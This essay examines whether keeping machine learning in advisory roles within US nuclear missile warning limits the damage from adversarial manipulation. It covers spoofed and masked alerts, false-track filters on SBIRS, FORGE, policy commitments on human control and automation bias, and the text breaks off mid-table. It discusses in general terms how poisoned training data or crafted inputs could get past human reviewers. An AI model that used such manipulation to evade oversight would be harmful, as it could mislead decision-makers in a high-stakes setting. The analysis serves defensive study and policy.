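# Whether confining machine learning to advisory roles contains adversarial failure in nuclear warning

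## How missile warning works and what an advisory role is

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the American version comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Missile warning is the first stage of NC3. Warning crews try to detect a launch, work out whether the missile threatens their own country or its allies, and pass that judgement up the chain of command while there is still time to use it.

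The United States accepts artificial intelligence in nuclear warning on the condition that people make the decisions. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, as head of U.S. Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human in the loop. The safety of this arrangement largely depends on the containment claim, the assumption that a wrong output from software that only advises cannot do harm because a person stands between the output and any action. The claim is easy to believe about ordinary mistakes but harder to assess when an adversary has manipulated the output. Whether it holds in that case depends on details of the warning chain, such as who sees which report and what they can do about it.

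### From the satellite to the president

The American warning system has the fullest public record. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch within minutes of liftoff, while the rocket motor is still burning. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile along its path. Radar detects the missile itself rather than its heat, so it provides a second measurement based on different physics, a practice known as dual phenomenology.

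The sensors feed data to processing stations. Before any officer forms a view, software there searches the data for signs of a launch or a ballistic trajectory and automatically generates an alert when the data pass a preset threshold, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. Warning crews check the output. For an attack on North America, the assessment then falls to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. In *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account from Air & Space Forces Magazine, the NORAD command director contacts sensor sites around the world at once, then tells the other command posts whether the launch is a threat.

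Those command posts talk to each other in formal conferences. Two U.S. senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the sequence in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* after investigating two false alarms that June. A missile display conference links the duty officers and ends when the NORAD commander judges whether the data show a threat. If a threat looks possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and directs first steps to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference adds the president, but nobody had ever convened one when the senators reported. In more recent work, the Congressional Research Service similarly says that the president would join an emergency conference if the system identified an attack or an anomalous event. All of this must happen within the flight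 time of a missile, which is about thirty minutes for one fired from another continent and less for one fired from a submarine.

Most events that enter the warning chain are dismissed early. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69, respectively. Over those eighteen months they also held four threat assessment conferences, none of which concerned a real attack. So the officers who do this job spend nearly all their time on events that turn out to be harmless.

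### Detection, discrimination and notification

Strategic Instruction 534-16, which U.S. Strategic Command issued in September 2011, is probably the most detailed public account of the rules for missile warning. The command released it in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request from the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. The institute's director, Peter Hayes, published a close reading in July 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation). Hayes (2026) notes that the document is fifteen years old, that the command blacked out parts of its 111 pages, and that a newer instruction may have replaced it. U.S. Space Command is also now independent of Strategic Command (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). The instruction is therefore better evidence of what the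 job involves than of who does it today or what equipment they use.

Strategic Command divides warning into three roles. *Detection* means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from the background, which includes the aurora, solar glare and known satellites. *Discrimination* means analysing the event's location, direction and other features to tell whether it threatens American interests. *Notification* means sending the results to command centres, by voice or from computer to computer, so they know who launched what, when and where.

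Each role carries a risk of what the instruction calls anomalous reports. The instruction says that the balance between performing the role and producing such reports can be adjusted, but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." In detection, for example, a more sensitive system misses fewer launches but reports more things that merely resemble one. Hart and Goldwater had called this balance a continuing problem thirty years before the instruction. No setting eliminates both missed launches and false reports, with or without machine learning, and an adversary can try to exploit whichever error the operators have chosen to tolerate.

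### Strategic and theatre warning

Operators balance speed against certainty differently depending on whom the warning is for. Strategic warning goes to the president and other national leaders and supports decisions about nuclear forces. (Analysts also use the term for longer-term notice that an attack may be coming.) The instruction requires strategic warning to be timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous". Theatre warning goes to forces in a region who may be under fire from shorter-range missiles. Because these missiles arrive so soon, theatre commanders adopted a policy called "assured" warning, under which they prioritise the fastest report over an unambiguous one and accept more false reports. This trade-off seems sensible for troops who mainly need to take cover.

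Theatre and strategic warning have separate policies, but their systems overlap. Hayes describes a single control station in Colorado that processes data from the same satellites for both, then sends theatre reports over one set of links and strategic reports over another. A fault in the shared part could therefore reach both audiences, including the one with little tolerance for error. Hayes also doubts that anyone can deliver unambiguous warning, given how degraded real information usually is, and calls designing around that notion "likely often misleading if not delusional." He may be overstating this, since a requirement can be worth having even if no one fully meets it, but some reports will still be ambiguous.

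Theatre crews also have written definitions of error. A *false report* is a released missile report that did not meet the release criteria or that concerned an event that did not occur. A *mission failure* is an event that met the criteria but that no operator released. *Event mistyping* is reporting a real event under the wrong type. The first two definitions go back to the theatre system's earlier directive, U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004). They should not be taken as the official vocabulary of strategic warning, though the same two failures are possible there.

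The 2004 definition of a false report required that the report fail the criteria *and* that the event did not occur. Read literally, this excludes a report that meets every criterion but describes an imaginary launch, which is what a competent deceiver would try to produce. The 2011 definition uses "or" instead, which closes the gap, whether or not anyone had deception in mind. The definition of mission failure is also loose, because it covers both an operator who saw the event and withheld it and an operator whose screen never showed it.

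### Errors that somebody chose

A learned component is software whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data by machine learning, whereas older software follows rules that people wrote. A written rule for a heat sensor might raise an alert if the signal stays above a certain brightness for a certain number of seconds. To build a learned version, engineers collect many past recordings, label each one as a launch, a forest fire, a glint of sunlight and so on, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program may pick up patterns that no one would have thought to write down, but no one can read through it and find the conditions under which it will be wrong.

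Every machine learning component makes some errors by chance, but an adversary chooses an input for the error it produces. The adversary may manipulate what the component receives in service or, much earlier, the data that engineers use to train it. In image recognition, researchers have known for over a decade that small deliberate changes to a picture, some of them invisible to a person, can lead a classifier to a confident wrong answer. Those results do not automatically carry over to warning systems, but the concern is recognised there too. Cortino and Murphy list "AI-enabled deception" among the effects that American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must withstand, alongside cyber attacks and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

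One of the false alarms that Hart and Goldwater investigated shows how much the difference matters to an officer. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in a NORAD communications device began putting the digit 2 in place of zeros in the part of a message that gave the number of attacking missiles. The 2s appeared at random in different fields and at different command posts. Within minutes the officers concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no launch, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts were looking at different figures.

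An adversary who knows what an attack looks like would try to remove at least two of those grounds by arranging an input that gives every post the same figures in a believable order. The sensors might still contradict the report, depending on where in the chain the manipulation occurs. An adversary can also wait for a crisis, when people expect a launch, whereas a chip can fail at any time.

Manipulation can produce three errors in a learned component that reports on missile events. A *spoofed alert* is a warning of an attack that is not happening, which would be a false report in the theatre vocabulary. Something similar happened without an adversary in October 1979, when a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. That report led to one of the four threat assessment conferences.

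A *masked alert* is a real event that the component misses, discards or ranks low because of the manipulation. If no operator releases a report of it, the result is a mission failure. The senators' list of threat assessment conferences contains no example, as one would expect, since people convene these conferences only in response to alerts.

The remaining error is *wrong characterisation*, where the officer is told of a real event but given the wrong type, origin, number or target. This can matter as much as an invented launch. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training. One of them generated an unusual "threat fan", roughly the spread of places that a missile might be heading for, and this was enough to trigger another of the four conferences.

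### Advice, filters and labels

A learned component has an advisory role when it informs a person who must act before anything further happens. In peacetime, for example, an operator must take two separate actions to send a theatre missile warning report, such as pressing the release button twice. If software drafted the report, its role would be advisory because the operator still had to release it. The second action guards against accidental release, but not against a report that looks right and is wrong. In a crisis or war, the site commander may waive the second action.

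The definition is stricter than the phrase "human in the loop". Saltini and colleagues describe a process in which software classifies initial alerts and escalates them by preset thresholds, and senior officials review the matter once it reaches a command centre. A learned component that set off such an alert by itself would not be advisory in the strict sense, even with many people in the loop later, because the alert would already have been raised before anyone acted.

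Among components that never send anything, some filter items out of the officer's view, and others only label them with a category or score. The 2011 instruction describes a simple filter that eliminates duplicate messages. Warning messages travel over a fast path and also over a slower one built to survive an attack. Once the fast copy has arrived, the software deletes the slow copy before processing. Event typing is an example of labeling. It marks the report with the class of missile, and the crew must correct the mark if better information comes in. Neither job needs machine learning, but a learned component could do either. For example, it could discard detections that it scores as sunlight, or show them with their scores. Some warning crews already work with learned software.

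This distinction complicates the containment claim. An officer who disagrees with a label can see the item on the screen and object. A filter is advisory only in a loose sense, because it removes items without anyone's approval, and the officer who is supposed to catch its mistakes never sees what it removed. Labels and filters are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. A score that ranks a detection four-hundredth on a list is formally a label, but it works as a filter if the crew gets through only the first fifty during a shift.

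## The argument that human review contains the error

Officials seldom state the containment claim outright. They say that people will keep the authority and leave listeners to infer that the advice is safe. General Cotton told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that "AI will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted in Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Encode, an advocacy group that helped Congress write a 2024 law on the subject, comes closer to stating the claim. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, it welcomes AI in early warning on the understanding that "final authorization for such consequential actions remains firmly under human control."

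The strongest version of the argument is that an advisory output does nothing by itself. Software that reports incoming missiles cannot launch any in return. The warning officer, the NORAD commander, the conference participants and the president must all believe the report before anyone can launch. An attacker who fools the software still has to fool these people, each of whom knows things the software does not. On this view, a successful manipulation causes, at worst, a few anxious minutes.

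People draw two different conclusions from this reasoning. The first is that no machine will launch a nuclear weapon, which a government can ensure by adopting a rule and building its equipment to match. The second is that no manipulated output will do harm. This is a prediction about how people, screens and sensors will perform under attack, and no rule can guarantee it. The containment claim is the second conclusion, while most official commitments are versions of the rule that would secure the first.

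### What governments have promised

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published that October, makes the broadest American promise. It commits to keeping a human in the loop for whatever is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A president would learn of an attack mainly through the warning system, so "informing" appears to cover warning. France, the United Kingdom and the United States used very similar words that year in a joint working paper for the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but did not mention AI.

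That wording has not spread. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI also contained it, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Britain's own defence AI strategy, also from 2022, is looser. Depp and Scharre (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that Britain promises there that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times," however it uses AI in its strategic systems. A government could keep that promise while using machine learning at every stage of warning.

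In the best-known commitment, made on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The commitment covers the decision itself but doesn't cover what the leaders would know when they made it.

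Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a further understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it too concerns launches.

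American law makes the same distinction more sharply. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, the U.S. Congress's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, became law on 23 December 2024. In it, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen the security of "early warning networks", but urged care that the new tools not expose the country's most critical strategic assets to compromise. It also made it national policy that AI should not weaken certain nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." The posture review referred to both "informing and executing", whereas this principle covers only execution, so the human action it protects comes after the president has decided.

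A defense authorization bill for 2027 would go further on launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The committee left out one senator's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The bill's more general rules may matter more to a warning officer, since they would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and require testers to check performance "against adaptive adversaries." It is unclear whether those rules would cover software that only advises a warning crew. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but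 the Senate's had cleared only the committee.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December, has the widest wording. It calls for human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology." The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of those six had promised something similar in 2022, so a vote against the text is weak evidence that a government wants to remove human control. The American delegation had objected to a companion resolution, saying it could lead to "a global governance regime", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on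 Military Use of AI* reports, and a dislike of UN rule-making on AI probably explains both votes. The Assembly put the nuclear question on its agenda again for 2026, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

Similar language failed at the NPT Review Conference in the spring of 2026. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals for human control of nuclear command systems at first had unusually broad support. One draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control." The next draft contained only a general reference to the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, as Elbahtimy shows in *One Day To Go*. According to InDepthNews (2026), Russia alone had opposed the earlier language on AI. The conference then ended with no agreed document, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference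 Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence about Iran.

In its statements, U.S. Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear order, distinguishes between using AI to authorise nuclear operations and using it for analysis. In August 2024 Cotton said that the command prohibits the first but sees AI as a valuable tool for analysing surveillance data, The Washington Times (2024) reported. By March 2026 Cotton's successor was calling AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's speech for the Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

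A few texts, mainly the posture review, the 2022 joint paper and the UN resolution, do cover the information behind a decision. But they require only that a human be present or in control, and don't specify what the human must be able to see. An officer who reads a machine's one-line conclusion and then presses the release button would therefore count as being in the loop.

### Why review might work

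The case for human review has considerable merit, whatever the official wording, because people have caught false alarms that machines produced. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer 2025) recounts that in 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite report of five American missiles, partly because a real attack was unlikely to be so small. Petrov could not have learned that from the satellite data. Depp and Scharre cite the case as an example of the contextual understanding that automated systems often lack.

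Political context should help against an attacker too. A forged signal may be technically flawless and still show an absurd attack, such as a handful of missiles from a country that has no quarrel with the target. An officer can reject it without knowing how the forgery worked. This protection is weakest in a crisis, when an attack is plausible.

Learned software might also make review easier by reducing ordinary errors. If it sorted harmless events better, warning crews could give the doubtful ones more attention. Messmer argues that faster analysis in early warning could leave leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. The United States made a broader version of this case to the UN in its October 2025 *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, saying that secure and robust AI would reduce unintentional harm "by improving situational awareness for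 commanders."

These gains are real if the software performs well, but they come from its average performance, and an attacker looks for the cases where it fails. A good record would then help the attacker, because the officer would have every reason to believe the software.

The Department of Defense offers a different reassurance in its posture review. It says that redundant sensors give high confidence in detecting and characterising an attack, that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation", and that the United States does not rely on launching its missiles while under attack. If a president can wait, it should become clear that an alert was spoofed when nothing lands. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, describes the United States as having a launch-on-warning policy that could leave less than twenty minutes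 to decide. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since the department also says it keeps the ability to launch under attack. As long as that option exists, a president could feel pressed to use it, and a false report would matter most in the minutes before it expires.

### Four conditions

For human review to contain a manipulated output, at least four things have to be true:

1. Every harmful output passes before a person.
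2. That person has independent evidence, meaning evidence that the manipulation has not altered and the learned component has not processed.
3. The person has time to use the evidence and is ready to use it.
4. The output does no harm before the person rules on it.

A system can meet three of these conditions and still fail. If an attacker gets a learned filter to delete a real launch from the data, the officer may never use the radar screen, the ten spare minutes or the excellent training. The deletion is also an output of the filter, and the argument applies to it only if somebody inspects what the filter removes.

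Without independent evidence, an officer can only ask how reliable the software usually is. The long list of people between the sensor and the president also gives less protection than it seems to, because if they all read the same manipulated report, they have only one piece of evidence among them. Depp and Scharre ask whether operators should see the raw data as well as the algorithm's conclusion, and whether the United States should run two AI systems, trained on different data, as a safeguard against spoofing. Either measure could expose a fault inside one program. Neither is sure to help if the attacker has altered what the sensor picked up, because the operators and both programs would then receive the same deceptive data.

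An officer with several minutes to decide may still defer to the machine out of automation bias, which means relying on its advice more than its accuracy warrants. Depp and Scharre think it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours and then spot the moment it goes wrong. They cite the American Patriot air defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, both times with people in the loop. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI systems.

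The condition about prior harm is easy to overlook because people usually think of the launch as the only harmful event. But the protective steps that a threat assessment conference can direct before the president joins have effects of their own. When an alert is masked, the harm is the delay, which grows until someone realizes there is a decision to make.

The reviewer does not have to be the first person to see the output. If a crew believes a false report but a commander with better evidence rejects it, the error still counts as contained, provided nothing harmful happened in between. However, each step up the chain takes minutes and gives more people a chance to act on the report. Meeting all four conditions would not guarantee a correct judgement, but it would give the reviewer a fair chance of one, which is about as much as any review can offer. The following sections test the conditions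 against what is publicly known about warning crews, past alerts and experiments with machine advice.

### Where analysts disagree

Few analysts who have written about the subject at length accept that a human decision is enough by itself, and even supporters of an advisory role attach conditions. Higgins wants AI to support decisions without making them, but adds that decision-makers should never rely solely on it for information, should always be able to check it against independent sources, and should have warning systems that still work when the AI fails. Higgins also wants AI to give leaders more time instead of speeding up the whole process, which affects whether anyone could use those independent sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* similarly says that better detection could strengthen deterrence, but only if governments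 manage hazards such as automation bias and exploitable software flaws.

Depp and Scharre think the answer depends on the function and the design. They support AI in early warning where it is done properly, and most of their questions concern what "properly" would involve. They ask which actions are "critical to informing" a president, and whether it would be acceptable for a person merely to deliver an algorithm's recommendation or whether someone must understand the data and form a separate judgement. They also show that the choice of label can matter a great deal. Software that detects signs of a missile being fuelled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch." An analyst who reads "fueling" might look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion, and the data may not support it.

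Scharre and Depp returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They call China's agreement to human control "a valuable first step" and say that much work remains. They also report that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. This is reassuring about the pace of change inside the nuclear system, but less so if the harmful advice comes from outside it.

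Shanahan's main worry is that leaders will have false confidence in the information they receive. Shanahan accepts that machines must not make the launch decision, but argues that agreement on this point overshadows this harder problem. Intelligence and surveillance systems adjacent to the nuclear system will use AI, and nuclear decision-makers "may be unaware that AI is shaping their understanding." This is a serious problem for the containment claim, because several people could read a manipulated output as an ordinary written assessment without knowing that it contained a machine's judgement to question. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, and doubts that anyone would have time to trace its influence once a crisis had begun.

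In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues more bluntly that "questions of human control are insufficient" because it is unclear what such control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they must rely on it to keep up. Williams does not conclude that human review must fail. Williams proposes a round of independent safety reviews in every nuclear-armed state because, in Williams's view, governments have only a limited understanding of the risks.

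Other writers at the Arms Control Association share the concern about what happens before a decision. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) finds that none of the main international efforts deals adequately with decision-support software. In the July 2026 speech, Kimball warns that faster processing may endanger human oversight of both the plans behind a decision and the decision itself.

All of this is expert argument, and none of these writers measures how often reviewers catch a bad output. Much of it also concerns accidents. Depp and Scharre ask about safeguards against spoofing, and Shanahan warns that errors from "adversarial manipulation" could spread between connected systems. But none of them traces a deliberate deception through the warning chain to see where a person could stop it.

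## Where machine learning already advises missile warning crews

Tracing a deception through the warning chain requires knowing what machine learning software the chain contains. Most of the public record comes from press releases, contract notices and interviews with the companies that build the software. These sources cover the software's purposes and dates fairly well, but they give poor information about what an officer's screen shows and leaves out, which matters most for the containment claim.

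### A filter for false tracks

The best-documented example is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of American satellites that detect missile launches. A track is the path that software draws through successive detections it attributes to one moving object.

The idea won a 2022 competition in which staff at Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, proposed quick improvements to existing equipment. Kane reported in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition* that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The proposed software would use dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to classify the event as real or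 false in real time. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 percent without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, gives the reduction as 70 percent, a difference neither organisation explains, and adds that the software draws on archived SBIRS tracks, both real and false.

The Space Force's figures imply that about five of the 6,500 events each month are real, or one in 1,201. Crews would see roughly 217 tracks a day and go most of a week between real events. An 80 percent cut in false tracks would remove about 5,200 a month and leave about 1,300, or 43 a day. Crews would still see 240 false tracks for every real one, or 360 if the cut is 70 percent. Even if the software works as claimed, an officer who dismissed every track would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

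These figures are averages, and real launches cluster. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, SBIRS helped warn American and Israeli forces of the Iranian strikes of April and October 2024, which the article calls the largest missile attacks in history. One night like that could include more real launches than the monthly average implies for a year.

The claim that the software discarded no real event bears directly on masked alerts, but the published accounts do not give the number of real tracks in the study. If its mix of real and false tracks matched the operational ratio, there were about 83 real ones. Zero misses in 83 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 percent, or roughly two real events a year. The study may well have included more real tracks, which would make the result stronger. But tests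 on ordinary tracks, however many, cannot establish how the software treats a real one that an adversary has shaped to look false.

John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET in January 2024 that engineers have to add new and modified foreign weapons to the training scenarios. Until they do, the software can only classify a new weapon by its similarity to old ones. A foreign state also decides what its own test launches look like, so it has some influence over the archive used to train the software.

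### Does it hide tracks or mark them?

Public sources do not make clear whether the software hides false tracks or only marks them, but the Space Force's accounts suggest that it hides them. Kane compared the idea to "spam filters for false missile events". Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, wrote that the software would reduce the false events "presented to operators". Sodders also quoted Anita McCorvey, who led the winning team, as wanting to minimise what operators have to read and evaluate so that they need only make the final decision.

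Stengel described a system that comes closer to labeling tracks. If a track does not look like a real missile, Stengel said, the system will still "present it to the operator, the human in the loop", who decides.

Both accounts could be true. The software might remove the tracks it scores as most certain to be false and flag the doubtful ones. Or it might move all the likely false tracks to a separate list, as an email program moves spam to a folder that few people open. Some kind of removal or demotion seems more likely, because it is hard to see how the software could reduce the workload by anything like 80 percent if it left every track on the main display.

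It is also unclear whether any crew uses the software. The Space Force expected to accept it for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Reim likewise reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start in 2025. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced that it did. This is weak evidence of a delay or cancellation, since armed forces often put software into service without announcing it. The Space Force may also have merged the work into a newer ground system that processes data from the same satellites.

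### FORGE, the new ground system

The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) missile warning system uses software from the company SciTec to turn raw sensor data into tracks and provide the screens crews use. In Breaking Defense's *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning* (2024), an interview that SciTec sponsored, SciTec vice president David Simenc said that FORGE has "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every level of the software. He credited machine learning, along with new image processing and signal detection, with making the system much more sensitive, so that it detects "more and stealthier threats sooner".

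The Space Force accepted the processing software for operations on 23 September 2025, at the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado. SciTec (2025) repeated the line about AI in its announcement, but the announcements from two Space Force commands do not mention AI. Space Systems Command says the delivery improved sensor processing, lengthened tracking and sped up detection. Space Operations Command, which the squadron belonged to, describes the software as "more automated" with the sensors.

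Other sources from 2025 suggest that learned software was still new to nuclear warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early warning as the work of rule-based AI, whose findings human operators validate. In March 2025 testimony quoted in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), General Cotton spoke of a "gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". SciTec has a commercial reason to advertise AI, but it is unlikely to have invented its use in a product that its customer had just tested and accepted. The squadron therefore probably uses learned components, though the announcements do not specify which steps they perform or describe their training data.

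If signal detection is one of those steps, machine learning determines which signals in satellite images can become tracks. A signal it misses never reaches a false-track filter or an officer. The same was true of older software with written rules, and no crew has ever inspected every pixel. Simenc said that the newer satellites also produce more detections, tracks and false alarms than the old ones, and Stengel made the same point about improving sensors in general. So as one learned component gets better at detection, crews have a greater need for another to sort through the results.

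Simenc expected FORGE to enter theatre operations in 2024 and strategic operations in 2026. Space Operations Command described the users of the warnings as "downrange", or in the field, so the 2025 acceptance looks like the start of theatre operations, a year late. It is not clear from the public announcements whether strategic crews have the software yet.

A growing share of American infrared warning will pass through FORGE. Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award* lists SBIRS and new satellites in four kinds of orbit among the sources FORGE is to support. Griffith (2026) reported in October, in *Firefly's SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data*, that SciTec had added more infrared data from geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Albon (2026)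 reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of an older warning constellation in September. The U.S. military launched the first satellite of that constellation in 1970.

FORGE also has users outside missile warning. The 2025 delivery included a workstation for an intelligence squadron. Simenc said that the Space Development Agency, which is building its own network of low-orbit tracking satellites, had already adopted some FORGE modules for its ground processing. An officer who compares reports from the two networks might therefore be comparing two outputs of the same code. The code will also keep changing, because SciTec can now update the operational system continuously. Engineers can fix a weakness quickly, but test results from last year's version may not apply to the version in use.

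Machine learning in the ground radars is harder to document. SciTec won a contract worth about $94 million in August 2026 to design a common architecture for upgrading the radars, according to its parent company, Firefly Aerospace (2026), but a common architecture is not evidence of machine learning. An award abstract from 2020, which Inknowvation reproduces, describes prototype algorithms to stop harmless objects from cluttering missile defence radars. The contractor had then tried them only on a stand-in problem.

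### Fusing sensors and intelligence

Fusion software combines reports from many sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner describe a NORAD tool called Pathfinder that does this with data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to stay in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see all of it together. With Pathfinder, operators can assess threats faster.

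The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that goes considerably further, combining live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports, then attributing events to particular weapons or actors. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to respond. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the project in missile defence, where crews must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The project description does not mention nuclear warning, but the software would interpret the same launches from similar sensors. Its conclusions could therefore reach nuclear decision-makers by the indirect route that worries Shanahan.

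The call requires software to display data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. An officer could then think about the result for as long as the situation permits, but five seconds is too short for an analyst to vet the fused picture before the officer sees it.

Some of DIU's requirements would help a reviewer, including confidence scores, transparent reasoning and data provenance (a record of where each piece of information came from). An officer who could see that an alert relied on a single satellite would know to call a radar site. The confidence score is less help against an attacker, because the input that produces a wrong answer can also produce a high score. DIU also hopes to uncover patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". If a company succeeds, officers will receive some conclusions that they cannot reproduce themselves from the same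 data.

The software would produce visual displays for operators and direct feeds to other machines to drive automated command-and-control workflows. Its alerts must support an analyst "in the loop", a human "on the loop" or an automated workflow. An analyst in the loop acts before anything else happens, whereas a human on the loop supervises a process that runs unless that person steps in. Only the first arrangement is strictly advisory. The same alert could advise an officer on screen and instruct another machine at the same time.

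DIU requires compliance with cybersecurity standards and counts validation on representative test cases in a bidder's favour, but it lists no test against deliberately deceptive data. It also favours companies that can retrain and redeploy their models automatically, although such retraining could give an attacker a way to influence the software in service. These criteria describe what DIU wants to buy, and the finished product may differ.

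### Russia and China

Much less is public about Russian and Chinese warning software. Russia's best-known automated nuclear system, Perimeter, dates from the Soviet period and is meant to pass on launch orders if an attack destroys the leadership. It is neither a warning aid nor a product of machine learning. Vladimir Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile attack warning system, but that reveals little about its software. Chinese researchers publish on using machine learning to recognise missiles in infrared and radar data, which shows interest and skill but not that any warning crew uses the results.

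This evidence is too thin to support a conclusion either way. The systems named here are American largely because the American government and its contractors announce what they buy and sell. Russian and Chinese crews may have comparable software, or more of it.

### What the officer receives

*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* (Ray, Conlon and colleagues, 2024) describes an American research prototype that combines three forms of advice on infrared satellite data: a filter for false data, a classifier that gives probabilities, and a tool that recommends data to the analyst. The researchers trained it on synthetic data and tried it with six Space Force satellite operators. The operators and the software together characterised the data more accurately than the software alone. The trial was small, but the result supports keeping a person involved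 in the analysis.

The table shows what each form gives the officer and what information may be lost before reaching them. The last column is partly inference, because public descriptions rarely cover it.

| Form of advice | Example | What the officer receives | What may be missing from the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | False Track Reduction, as the Space Force describes it | A shorter list of tracks | Tracks that the software scored as false |
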